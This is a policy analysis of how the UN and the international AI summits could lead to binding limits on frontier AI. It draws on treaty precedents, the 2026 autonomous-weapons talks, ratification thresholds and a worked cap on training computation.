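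According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that its members had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Either Russia or the United States could have blocked it. Long talks can therefore get hostile governments to agree on a description of what rules might contain, provided that no government has to promise to follow them.

Large majorities in the General Assembly wanted further action on lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted a resolution on them in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to a United Nations press release. The 2025 vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that an Assembly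 committee called for negotiations on 29 October 2026 by 163 votes to 5. China abstained, and the opponents included the United States and Israel, which both develop these weapons. Neither had voted against the 2024 resolution, and the size of the majority had barely changed since then.

The decision belonged to the convention's 128 parties, who met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch and two other campaigning groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in their joint appeal, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. China made no immediate commitment but said it would favour a binding instrument once conditions had "matured".

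Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the proposal did not win the consensus that the parties require, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The parties agreed instead to spend two more years developing an instrument. The experts are also to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because, the conference's Swiss president said, some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The drafters of the 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue had made a similar change when they replaced "negotiations" with "consultations".

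Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Her assessment is fair, because two years of talks with the legal status left open is closer to what the majority wanted than the American proposal was. A diplomat from a country that supports new rules told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). But even if the talks go well, governments will have taken fourteen years to reach a text that may not be binding. Meanwhile, armies are putting more autonomy into their weapons. Existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but it has no specific rule about how much control a person must keep.

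Human Rights Watch blames states that use the consensus rule to block progress, and some observers want to move the talks elsewhere. The 1997 landmine treaty is a precedent, since its supporters wrote it outside the UN after the same weapons convention had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many other countries destroyed their stocks, and trade in mines nearly stopped. Such a norm can still prove weak under threat, as it did in 2025 when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because of Russia.

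Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would do little if only countries that do not make them joined. The warning is somewhat too pessimistic for cheap weapons that dozens of armies might otherwise buy, but it applies more strongly to frontier AI, which few countries can build.

### What separates the cases

Consent from the states that hold the technology comes closest to explaining the results. Almost all of them consented to the ozone treaty, three of the four nuclear powers of the day consented to the test ban, and no nuclear power consented to the prohibition of nuclear weapons. The number of supporting states explains much less. The Partial Test Ban Treaty began with three signatures and ended its parties' atmospheric nuclear tests, while the support of 163 states has not yet led to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Consent alone is not enough, though. As the climate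 convention shows, a state can agree to a treaty precisely because it contains no limit.

Those states consented more readily when they had a substitute. DuPont expected to have other gases to sell, and the nuclear powers could still test underground. Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons often had an ally that promised to defend them with its own, as West Germany and Japan did. Fossil fuels had no cheap replacement in 1992. A ban on using AI to design pathogens would cost developers almost nothing, since almost none of their customers want to do that. A low cap on training computation would be more like a limit on fossil fuels. Developers could sell smaller or more specialised models, but nobody yet offers a safer kind of system that does everything a frontier model does.

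How much each agreement could cover depended on how it could be verified. In 1963, negotiators banned only the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance. CFCs came from a few factories that reported their production, and inspectors could weigh nuclear material. AI inspectors could count chips, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A first AI agreement that followed the 1963 approach would limit what parties can already check and leave limits on what the chips compute for later.

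Time helped most when people used it to prepare. The three powers could finish the test ban treaty in Moscow in under two weeks because five years of failed talks had shown them where they disagreed, and because the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides. The ozone negotiators already had a convention and a set of experts when news of the hole over Antarctica arrived. In both cases, the groundwork seemed to be achieving little until events made governments willing to use it. This is the best historical argument for the Panel and the Dialogue.

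### How far the comparison holds

These are only seven cases, and the share that ended in a treaty, six of the seven, is high because people look for precedents among treaties. The UN also ran an intergovernmental panel on forests from 1995 to 1997, and then a forum on forests. Neither led to a forest convention, and the General Assembly settled for a non-binding text in 2007. The success rate would be much lower if it included every UN expert group that wrote reports for years without leading to a treaty.

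Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments already inclined to act may set up a scientific body as a first step, and the body then gets credit for a decision they had partly made. Creating the AI Panel required far less commitment than that, as became clear within months when the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members.

The ozone case resembles AI more closely than the nuclear cases do, because private companies made CFCs, as they now make AI. But CFCs were a small part of the chemical industry's business, and no government thought they would determine which country dominated the century.

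The older technologies also changed more slowly than AI does. The CFCs that the Montreal negotiators listed in 1987 were the same chemicals ten years later. METR has measured growth in the length of task that AI agents can complete. If that growth continued for four years, the time from the founding of the IPCC to the Framework Convention, task length would increase more than a hundredfold at the slow end of METR's range and about four-thousandfold at the fast end. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even at a fraction of that pace, negotiators who took as long as the fastest scientific precedent did would finish with a text about systems that did not exist when they started.

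## What steps would lead from the two bodies to a binding agreement?

Governments can set a binding limit on frontier AI through an ordinary treaty, a framework convention with later protocols, a Security Council decision, or a treaty that founds a new agency. The Panel and the Dialogue could help with all of these, mostly in the early stages. But neither body can open negotiations, and the 2025 resolution has no clause on what should follow if the Panel finds a grave danger. A state has to propose the next step, and others have to accept it.

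### An ordinary treaty

Many UN treaties start with a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations. States then have to make a fresh decision at every stage.

| Step | What states decide | What the Panel or the Dialogue could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Assembly votes to open talks and defines their subject | Evidence of a danger that crosses borders, and a common understanding that names it as a priority |
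| Negotiating committee | Its members choose a chair, a venue and a voting rule | Delegates who already know the subject and each other |
| Drafting | They settle the definitions, the limit, verification and the response to a breach | Comparisons of thresholds, with estimates of what each would cover |
| Adoption | The Assembly or a conference accepts the final text | Nothing formal |
| Signature and ratification | Each government decides for itself | Findings that ministers can use in their own parliaments |
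| Entry into force | Enough states ratify to meet the treaty's own condition | Figures on who has the computing power |
| National law | Each party passes laws and chooses a regulator | Guidance for small administrations, through UN training programmes |

Any member state can propose the mandate, and it matters which of the General Assembly's committees considers it. The First Committee handles disarmament, so a mandate from there could cover military AI, which the Panel and the Dialogue cannot address. The Second Committee handles development, and its diplomats would probably tie any limit to finance and technology sharing. The sponsors would also need the UN, which is short of money, to fund meetings and interpreters.

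At this stage, the Panel can help most by giving politicians a finding to quote. In Barbados in November 2026, Guterres cited the Panel's first report as evidence that "AI guardrails are trailing capabilities", according to Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*. He then asked governments for common safeguards, a demand the Panel is not allowed to make in its reports.

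The Dialogue mainly gives countries practice in discussing AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He was almost certainly not counting the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, which every member state could debate. But if even half of those delegations were new to the subject, a treaty committee would benefit from their having met at the Dialogue first.

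Ratification is probably the hardest step. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Presidents have sometimes avoided that vote. The United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without one, because existing American law allowed the government to meet the convention's obligations. A president could do the same with an AI treaty only if Congress had first passed a law that allowed the government to comply. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties.

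The condition for entry into force determines who can hold up the treaty. Suppose a cap on training computation took effect once ratifying states held a given share of the world's known large-scale computing power. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75%, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Any threshold above 25% would then require the United States to ratify, and any threshold above 85% would require China too. A two-thirds threshold, like the Montreal Protocol's, could bind the United States while leaving China free, which the Senate would be very unlikely to accept. A 90% threshold would prevent this, but either country could then keep the treaty out of force for everyone, as holdouts have done with the comprehensive nuclear test ban.

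Governments can shorten the wait for a treaty by agreeing to apply it provisionally before it enters into force, as Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. They applied the world's main trade agreement, the GATT, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. A duty to share reports of serious AI incidents would suit provisional application because a state that changed its mind would have lost very little.

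### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention goes through the same steps, but governments have less to disagree about in the first text. An AI convention could define frontier AI, require states to report serious incidents, set up a yearly conference of the parties and set rules for adopting protocols. A cap or a testing duty would come later in a protocol, which each state would have to ratify separately.

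The Panel fits this route best. The parties to the climate convention rely on the IPCC, although the IPCC is not part of that convention. Parties to an AI convention could use the Panel's reports in the same way, without changing its mandate. They would need their own technical committee for recommendations on thresholds. The Dialogue could meet in the same week as the conference of the parties but could not replace it, because the Dialogue cannot make decisions.

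The drafters' most important choice would be how the parties can change a cap. If every change needed a new round of ratifications, the cap would nearly always be out of date. Shipping has a faster method called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If an AI convention used computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could block any amendment by itself. This would be a limited defect, because a cap that the United States had rejected would achieve little anyway.

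A government can join a framework and then refuse every protocol. The 1980 convention on conventional weapons partly solved this by opening with three protocols and requiring states to accept at least two of them to join. Negotiators of an AI framework could do the same with protocols that ban using AI to design pathogens and require incidents to be reported. But some governments would then stay out, so this works only if the first protocols are easy to accept.

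### A Security Council decision

A Security Council decision would be much faster, because no state has to ratify it. The Council would need to pass a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace, with at least nine votes and no veto. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto, so the United States could let a resolution on AI pass without voting for it.

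The model is resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. It obliges every UN member to outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology that could help such actors obtain them. A committee of the Council monitors how states carry out the resolution.

Part of a ban on designing pathogens with AI therefore already exists. States must prohibit non-state actors from developing biological weapons, whatever tools they use. The resolution also covers weapons-related technology on national control lists, so it would arguably cover AI models that a country added to its list. But no clause explicitly requires AI developers to prevent their models from helping someone develop these weapons. A new resolution could oblige states to make developers test for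 this danger and protect their most capable models from theft.

Resolution 1540 passed partly because it required so little of the permanent members. It targeted terrorists and left existing nuclear arsenals alone. A Council decision against criminal misuse of AI could appeal to the permanent members for the same reason, but a cap on training computation would restrict American and Chinese companies first. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but that is well short of a promise to accept a cap. The United States told the Council in September that it opposed global governance of AI, so under its present policy it would probably veto a cap.

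Neither UN body has a formal role in this route. The Panel could supply evidence that AI misuse threatens the peace, as long as it covers only misuse by criminals and other civilians. The Dialogue could ease concerns about legitimacy. In 2004 several governments objected to fifteen states making law for everyone else, and many of them will object again. If all 193 members were heard before the vote, the Council would learn which duties small states could carry out, though states outside the Council would still have no say in the decision. Many countries still have gaps in the laws that resolution 1540 requires, two decades after the Council adopted it.

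### A new agency

On 21 September 2026 Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, 22 leaders ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They also want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

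The first signatories came from twenty states and the European Commission. By 20 November, 32 states supported the appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. The group still has some leverage because it includes the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. The appeal sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

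States would still have to agree to create an AI agency and then, separately, to let it inspect them, as they did with the IAEA. The first agreement would be easier to get. Governments negotiated the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, which came into force in 1957 after eighteen states had ratified it, including at least three of five named states with advanced nuclear programmes. Joining the agency did not open a country's reactors to general inspection. Most of the inspectors' rights come from separate agreements between the agency and each state, which states usually sign because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to.

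States could also start with a smaller step than a treaty. The General Assembly can set up an institution by resolution, as it did with the UN Environment Programme in 1972. Such a body could publish standards and call meetings, but it could enter a data centre only if the host government allowed it. Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

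The Panel could describe the candidate thresholds for an agency and the evidence behind them. It could not tell the agency when a company had crossed one, because it has no right to examine unreleased models. The Dialogue would mainly help find more supporters for the agency, particularly among governments that fear it would restrict their access to AI.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says Europe and the United States could already enforce their existing laws and hold developers liable. He is right that an agreement would take years, but governments can enforce current law while they negotiate, and neither European nor American law reaches a developer that works and sells only in other countries.

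### The 2026 deadline for red lines

The best-known attempt to hurry governments was the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 by the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, with robust enforcement, that define what AI must never do or be used for. The organisers suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments.

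In early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had no such agreement. In late November, Guterres was still asking them to "begin discussions" on a much looser framework. The areas of convergence from the first Dialogue do not include red lines. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal adopts part of the idea by proposing capability thresholds, but crossing one would lead to a meeting of states rather than a prohibition.

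The call's fifteen-month deadline was unrealistic for a treaty, since even the quickest of the earlier treaties took about four years from the first scientific body or conference. A political declaration on one or two red lines would have been possible in that time. Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the United Nations, and Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, now lead the Panel. Their position gives them better access to governments, but they cannot repeat the call's demand in the Panel's reports.

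### The Bridgetown summit and the proposed framework

Barbados and the UN hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres used it to ask member states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. As allAfrica lists them, the framework would contain:

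- safety measures that all countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and safeguards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation of advanced AI models, and oversight of them
- help for every country in applying all this

Guterres wants countries to use comparable assessments and common terms and to share lessons from serious incidents, without all adopting the same model of regulation, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

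The framework would not bind anyone. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," said Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, in Global Issues. He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. This is hard to reconcile with some of what Guterres asked for. Independent evaluation of advanced models means little if a developer can refuse it, and "requirements" implies that someone has the authority to impose them. Gill's description is probably closer to what governments would accept now. The two positions could still be compatible if national laws or a later treaty made parts of the framework compulsory.

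Speakers at the summit proposed other ways to give such rules some force. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. Emmanuel Macron argued by video that companies should have to agree to the principles of a French-led appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security, before they can enter markets. Neither idea needs a treaty. But a company could easily do without customers in Barbados, so small states would have to make such demands together. A kill switch would also protect a country only from models that run on the company's own computers.

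#### Who answered

The summit had no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

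Organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the framework. It was also unclear which states would formally support the call. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about three billion dollars for a fund to build AI capacity, but the hosts' declaration names no donors. Many developing countries seem to want a bargain in which they accept rules in return for technology, and the lack of named donors weakens it.

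The Panel published a thematic brief on capacity-building the day before the summit. The brief stresses the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, in which models can be less safe. That gives a country without an AI industry a practical reason to care about common tests, although the brief recommends nothing like a cap. Its timing also shows that the Panel can schedule its work to suit a diplomatic meeting, which would be useful if governments were negotiating a treaty.

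### Who will succeed Guterres?

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and as of early December he had no chosen successor. He plans to advise his successor to give special attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The Security Council recommends a candidate, who needs nine votes and no veto, and the General Assembly then appoints the Secretary-General.

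Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports the results of the Council's tenth straw poll, held on 30 November. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, but two of those against came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who runs the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against. The five permanent members disagree about AI, among other subjects, so a candidate with strong views on regulating it may have reason not to voice them.

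The leading candidates' earlier remarks on AI are of limited help in predicting what they would do. In 2025 Grynspan called for stronger international cooperation to create a global AI framework, and her agency warned that AI's benefits might go to a few countries and companies. Grossi has promoted nuclear power as a source of electricity for AI data centres. He also knows better than the other candidates how an inspection agency works, but he might not want one for AI.

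The UN Charter has no procedure for when a Secretary-General's term ends without a successor. According to Fakti.bg's *The UN Still Has No Successor to Guterres* (2026), diplomats have discussed extending Guterres's term or naming an acting Secretary-General. A former UN official told Reuters that without either step, the Assembly and the Council could keep working, but key appointments and the budget would run into trouble.

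The Dialogue should be fairly safe from such a gap, because the Assembly's President appoints its chairs. The proposed framework is more exposed because it is Guterres's own initiative, and his successor could drop it. The new Secretary-General will normally serve for five years, according to UN News' *Security Council lays the ground in the race for the next Secretary-General* (2025). That term would cover the Compact's review and the first years of any treaty talks.

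### The openings in 2027

| Date | Occasion | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2027 | The Panel's first comprehensive report | Ask it beforehand to compare thresholds for a limit |
| 3 and 4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, in New York | Use the consultations to agree on priorities |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The Assembly's 82nd session, with the review of the Global Digital Compact | Change the two bodies' mandates, or open treaty talks |
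| November 2027 | Guterres's target date for the framework | Endorse a text, if anyone has drafted one |

The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of South Korea, according to the United Nations. They took on the task on 16 October 2026, about six and a half months before the meeting. Their consultations on common understandings are the earliest chance to get frontier AI into a text that governments agree on. The six elements of Guterres's framework would make a reasonable first draft, since several, such as common testing and transparency, already had support in Geneva. South Korea hosted the 2024 AI summit, so Cha's government has some experience of getting countries to agree on language about frontier AI.

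The UN General Assembly scheduled the Compact's review for its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and lasts about a year. The date is sometimes wrongly given as May 2027, probably because the Dialogue, whose consultations feed into the review, meets that month. Governments will therefore have at least four months after the Dialogue to turn common understandings into a proposal.

The Assembly can open treaty talks whenever enough states vote for them, so the review is a convenient occasion but not legally required. In committee, 136 states voted yes or no on Russia's AI draft in November 2026. With the same turnout, a simple majority would be 69 votes. The 32 states behind the Norwegian and Finnish appeal would need 37 more votes to start negotiations, or 59 more if the Assembly decided that the question required a two-thirds majority.

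## Could the UN carry limits on frontier AI better than the summits?

The United States and China have twice endorsed the same text at the AI summits, but neither text obliged them to do anything. The UN could make a limit on frontier AI permanent, offer a way to turn it into law and strengthen the claim that it is fair, but the American government rejects the UN's authority over AI. A limit would therefore probably have to start with a few powers, and the UN would be most useful for extending it to all other countries.

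### What the summits have produced

| Summit | Who endorsed the main government text | United States and China | Other main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both endorsed it | A scientific report and Britain's AI Safety Institute |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | The United States did, China did not | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
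| Paris, February 2025 | Over 60 signatories | China did, the United States did not | Mostly investment and public-interest projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Both endorsed it | Voluntary principles and shared platforms |

None of these texts is binding. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but promised only to study the risks together and to build their own policies, "recognising our approaches may differ". Only three of the 28 countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were African. The summit's practical results have lasted better than the declaration. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government listed among them a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which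 became the International AI Safety Report, and a national institute to test advanced models.

Of the summits, Seoul came closest to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can enforce the promise. Governments in Seoul also agreed to work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit. France, the next host, chose a broader agenda, and the shared thresholds never appeared.

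The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It drew people from more than 100 countries, and Canada signed the final statement but the United States did not, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Britain, which had started the series, also declined to sign. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* puts the total at more than 60 signatories.

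A year later in New Delhi, both the United States and China were back among the endorsers, Fortune (2026) reported. The number of endorsers later rose to 91, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The declaration had no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Their absence was probably not a late concession, since a revised draft held by the Council of the EU, with the list of countries still blank, already described its guidelines as "voluntary and non-binding". Between the first summit and the fourth, the number of countries tripled and the subject widened from frontier risk to skills, social inclusion and energy.

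The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The hosts have a budget of about six million francs and have dropped the usual meeting of heads of state and government to save money, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, favours international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Governments are unlikely to agree on a cap at a summit that their leaders won't attend and whose host wants minimal rules.

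### Six tests for a venue

| Test | What it asks | Which venue does better |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Do the states that hold the technology take part? | The summits, narrowly |
| Legitimacy | Will countries outside the leading group accept the result as fair? | The UN |
| Legal authority | Can the venue create a duty, or open talks that lead to one? | The UN |
| Verification | Can anyone connected with the venue check compliance? | The summits for testing models, neither for counting computation |
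| Speed of revision | How quickly can a limit change when the technology does? | The summits, in theory |
| Continuity | Will the venue still exist, and still be working on limits, in five years? | The UN |

Participation is the most important of these tests. In the earlier treaties, consent from the states that held the technology explained the results better than anything else, so a venue that fails on participation can't make up for it by passing the other tests.

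#### Participation

The United States voted against appointing the Panel on 12 February 2026 and endorsed the New Delhi Declaration nine days later. Evidently it objects more to the UN having a say over AI than to signing texts on AI with other countries. This gives the summits only a small advantage, because a declaration with no commitments requires almost nothing of the governments that endorse it. China has taken part in both the UN process and the summits. Nobody has yet asked either country to accept a limit at a summit, so their attendance is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a request.

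#### Legitimacy

Even the New Delhi list covers fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. Summit hosts also tend to give company executives access to the leaders. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the leaders for a working lunch, according to Brookings. Leaders can learn a lot that way, since the companies know more about their models than any government does. But a government that wasn't at the lunch can fairly object to any rule that comes out of it, because the companies to be regulated were there.

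The UN's universal membership addresses that complaint, but it doesn't produce agreement. The 79 to 57 vote on Russia's draft in November 2026 was about as legitimate as a UN procedure can be, but it still left a large minority opposed.

#### Legal authority

Governments at a summit could draft a treaty without the UN's approval, and the Dialogue has no more power to bind anyone than a summit does. The UN's advantage is that the General Assembly can open negotiations by majority vote and the Security Council can impose duties on every member. The summit series has no voting rule, so in practice an unwilling government just doesn't sign the text.

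#### Verification

The most useful thing to come out of the summits is the group of national institutes, Britain's among them, that can test what a model can do if its developer cooperates. The Panel cannot run such tests. The UN can cite the IAEA as evidence that governments sometimes let international inspectors in, but the IAEA has no role in AI, and neither the UN nor the summits have anyone who could count chips in a data centre.

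#### Speed of revision

A summit can replace the previous summit's text in two days, without ratification. But the gaps between summits have grown every time, from under seven months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. UN treaties usually take even longer to update, unless the drafters include a quick amendment procedure.

#### Continuity

Each host chooses its summit's subject and even its name. The first was a "Safety" summit, the third an "Action" summit and the fourth an "Impact" summit. There is no permanent secretariat to remind a new host of earlier promises, which is how the Seoul thresholds could disappear. Swiss officials seem aware of the problem. They want the 2027 meeting to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026).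 The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026), so the series will continue for a while.

The UN's advantage over the summits in continuity is smaller than it appears. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings said that the Panel has a three-year remit and that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more. Their description is stricter than the 2025 resolution, which sets no end date, though someone will have to arrange a third Dialogue. The General Assembly, where governments could negotiate a treaty, is permanent.

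### A cap on training computation, taken through both venues

Suppose governments wanted to forbid any single training run above 10^27 operations. With the chips from the earlier example, which perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of capacity, a developer training for 100 days would reach the cap with

10^27 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 290,000 chips.

A developer could also use fewer chips for longer, about nineteen months with a cluster of 50,000. If governments registered every cluster of at least that size, inspectors would have a long time to notice a developer trying to stay below the threshold, unless the developer linked several unregistered clusters.

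#### Who has to join

By the Panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90% of known large-scale computing power. The cap could still cover up to 85% of the known total if only China refused, 25% if only the United States refused, and 10% if both did. The 85% figure is too optimistic, since Washington would be unlikely to restrain its own companies while Chinese ones carried on.

A second group of countries matters because they supply the chips. The Netherlands makes the machines essential to producing them, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The People's Republic of China has held China's UN seat since 1971, and Taiwan is not a member, so it has no vote in the General Assembly and could not normally join a treaty open only to UN members. Beijing would also object to any clause that treated Taiwan as a state.

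There are ways around this. IAEA inspectors have continued to check nuclear material in Taiwan since 1971, under an arrangement that involves the United States, and Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". A cap could use a similar formula to get reports on chip shipments. The summits haven't solved the problem either, as Taiwan was not on the Bletchley list. Pax Silica, a non-binding American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, comes closest. By June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands and the EU, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement, according to Brookings.

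#### What happens if the United States or China refuses

At the UN, a majority could open talks and finish a treaty over the objections of either country. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, so if the United States stayed out, American companies could still do their largest training runs at home.

The parties could try to pressure the country that stayed out, which would be much easier with China than with the United States. A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control nearly every step of the chip supply, and Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A coalition without the United States would have to threaten to cut American companies off from Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips. Taiwan relies on American support against a possible Chinese attack, so it would be very unlikely to agree.

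A government's refusal to sign a summit declaration has almost no effect on anyone. When the United States declined to sign in Paris, the others published the statement without it. This lets the summits continue, but a cap in a declaration would restrain only governments that already wanted one. The advantage of a declaration is that a US president can endorse it without asking the Senate, though he would then need a national law to apply it. The executive order on frontier models that Donald Trump signed in June 2026 does not provide one, because it relies on developers voluntarily giving the government access before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

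#### Who checks

A UN treaty could create an inspectorate with the right to visit registered clusters, read power records and compare them with chip sales. Hiring and equipping the inspectors would take years, and each party would have to let them in. The inspectors would also need a way to tell training from ordinary use, which they could not do by counting chips.

A summit would have to rely on national institutes. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from five major developers before release, according to Brookings. These evaluations measure what a finished model can do, not how much computation went into it. Each government would in effect certify its own companies. Britain and Canada might accept each other's certifications, but the United States and China probably would not.

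#### How the cap changes

If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year (an illustrative rate), the cap would have to fall at the same rate to go on blocking the same models:

cap after *t* years = original cap ÷ 3^*t*.

An amendment that took two years would leave the cap nine times too high by the time it took effect. A sixteen-month wait for the next summit, like the one before Geneva, would leave it more than four times too high. Neither venue is fast enough if governments have to agree on each change from scratch.

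It would be better to write the reductions into the original agreement and let a technical committee suspend them by a stated majority. Governments would then have to act to loosen the cap, so delay would no longer favour developers. This requires a permanent committee that all parties accept, and the UN has far more experience running such committees than the summit hosts. But developers would dispute the rate of reduction, and a committee with American and Chinese members would face that pressure every year.

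### The case for a universal forum

Supporters of the UN, including Camelli and de Mooij, can point to its members' equal standing. A government that helped write a limit has less excuse for ignoring it. Pakistan's delegate in Geneva feared that a few countries would make rules that bind many others, and a limit set by a small group would confirm that fear.

The case for universal membership is much stronger for a ban on misuse than for a cap on the largest developers. Critics say that small states' consent makes little difference to a cap on training runs they couldn't afford anyway, and today this is true of perhaps 150 countries. But someone with a downloaded model could break a ban on using AI to design pathogens in any country, and a country with no law against it would be a safe place to do so.

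Supporters can also argue that a limit joined by only a few countries would push development to the others. A Gulf state with cheap energy, for example, might welcome a data centre that American rules no longer allowed. If every state had joined, developers could not legally avoid the limit by moving.

The standard reply is that a developer needs chips as well as a welcoming government, and the few suppliers of those chips can refuse to sell them. This is convincing for the largest training runs, at least for now. It weakens as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls, because the chips already sold around the world would eventually be enough. Smuggling and new suppliers would weaken it further. A cap could therefore start with a few parties but need more of them over time.

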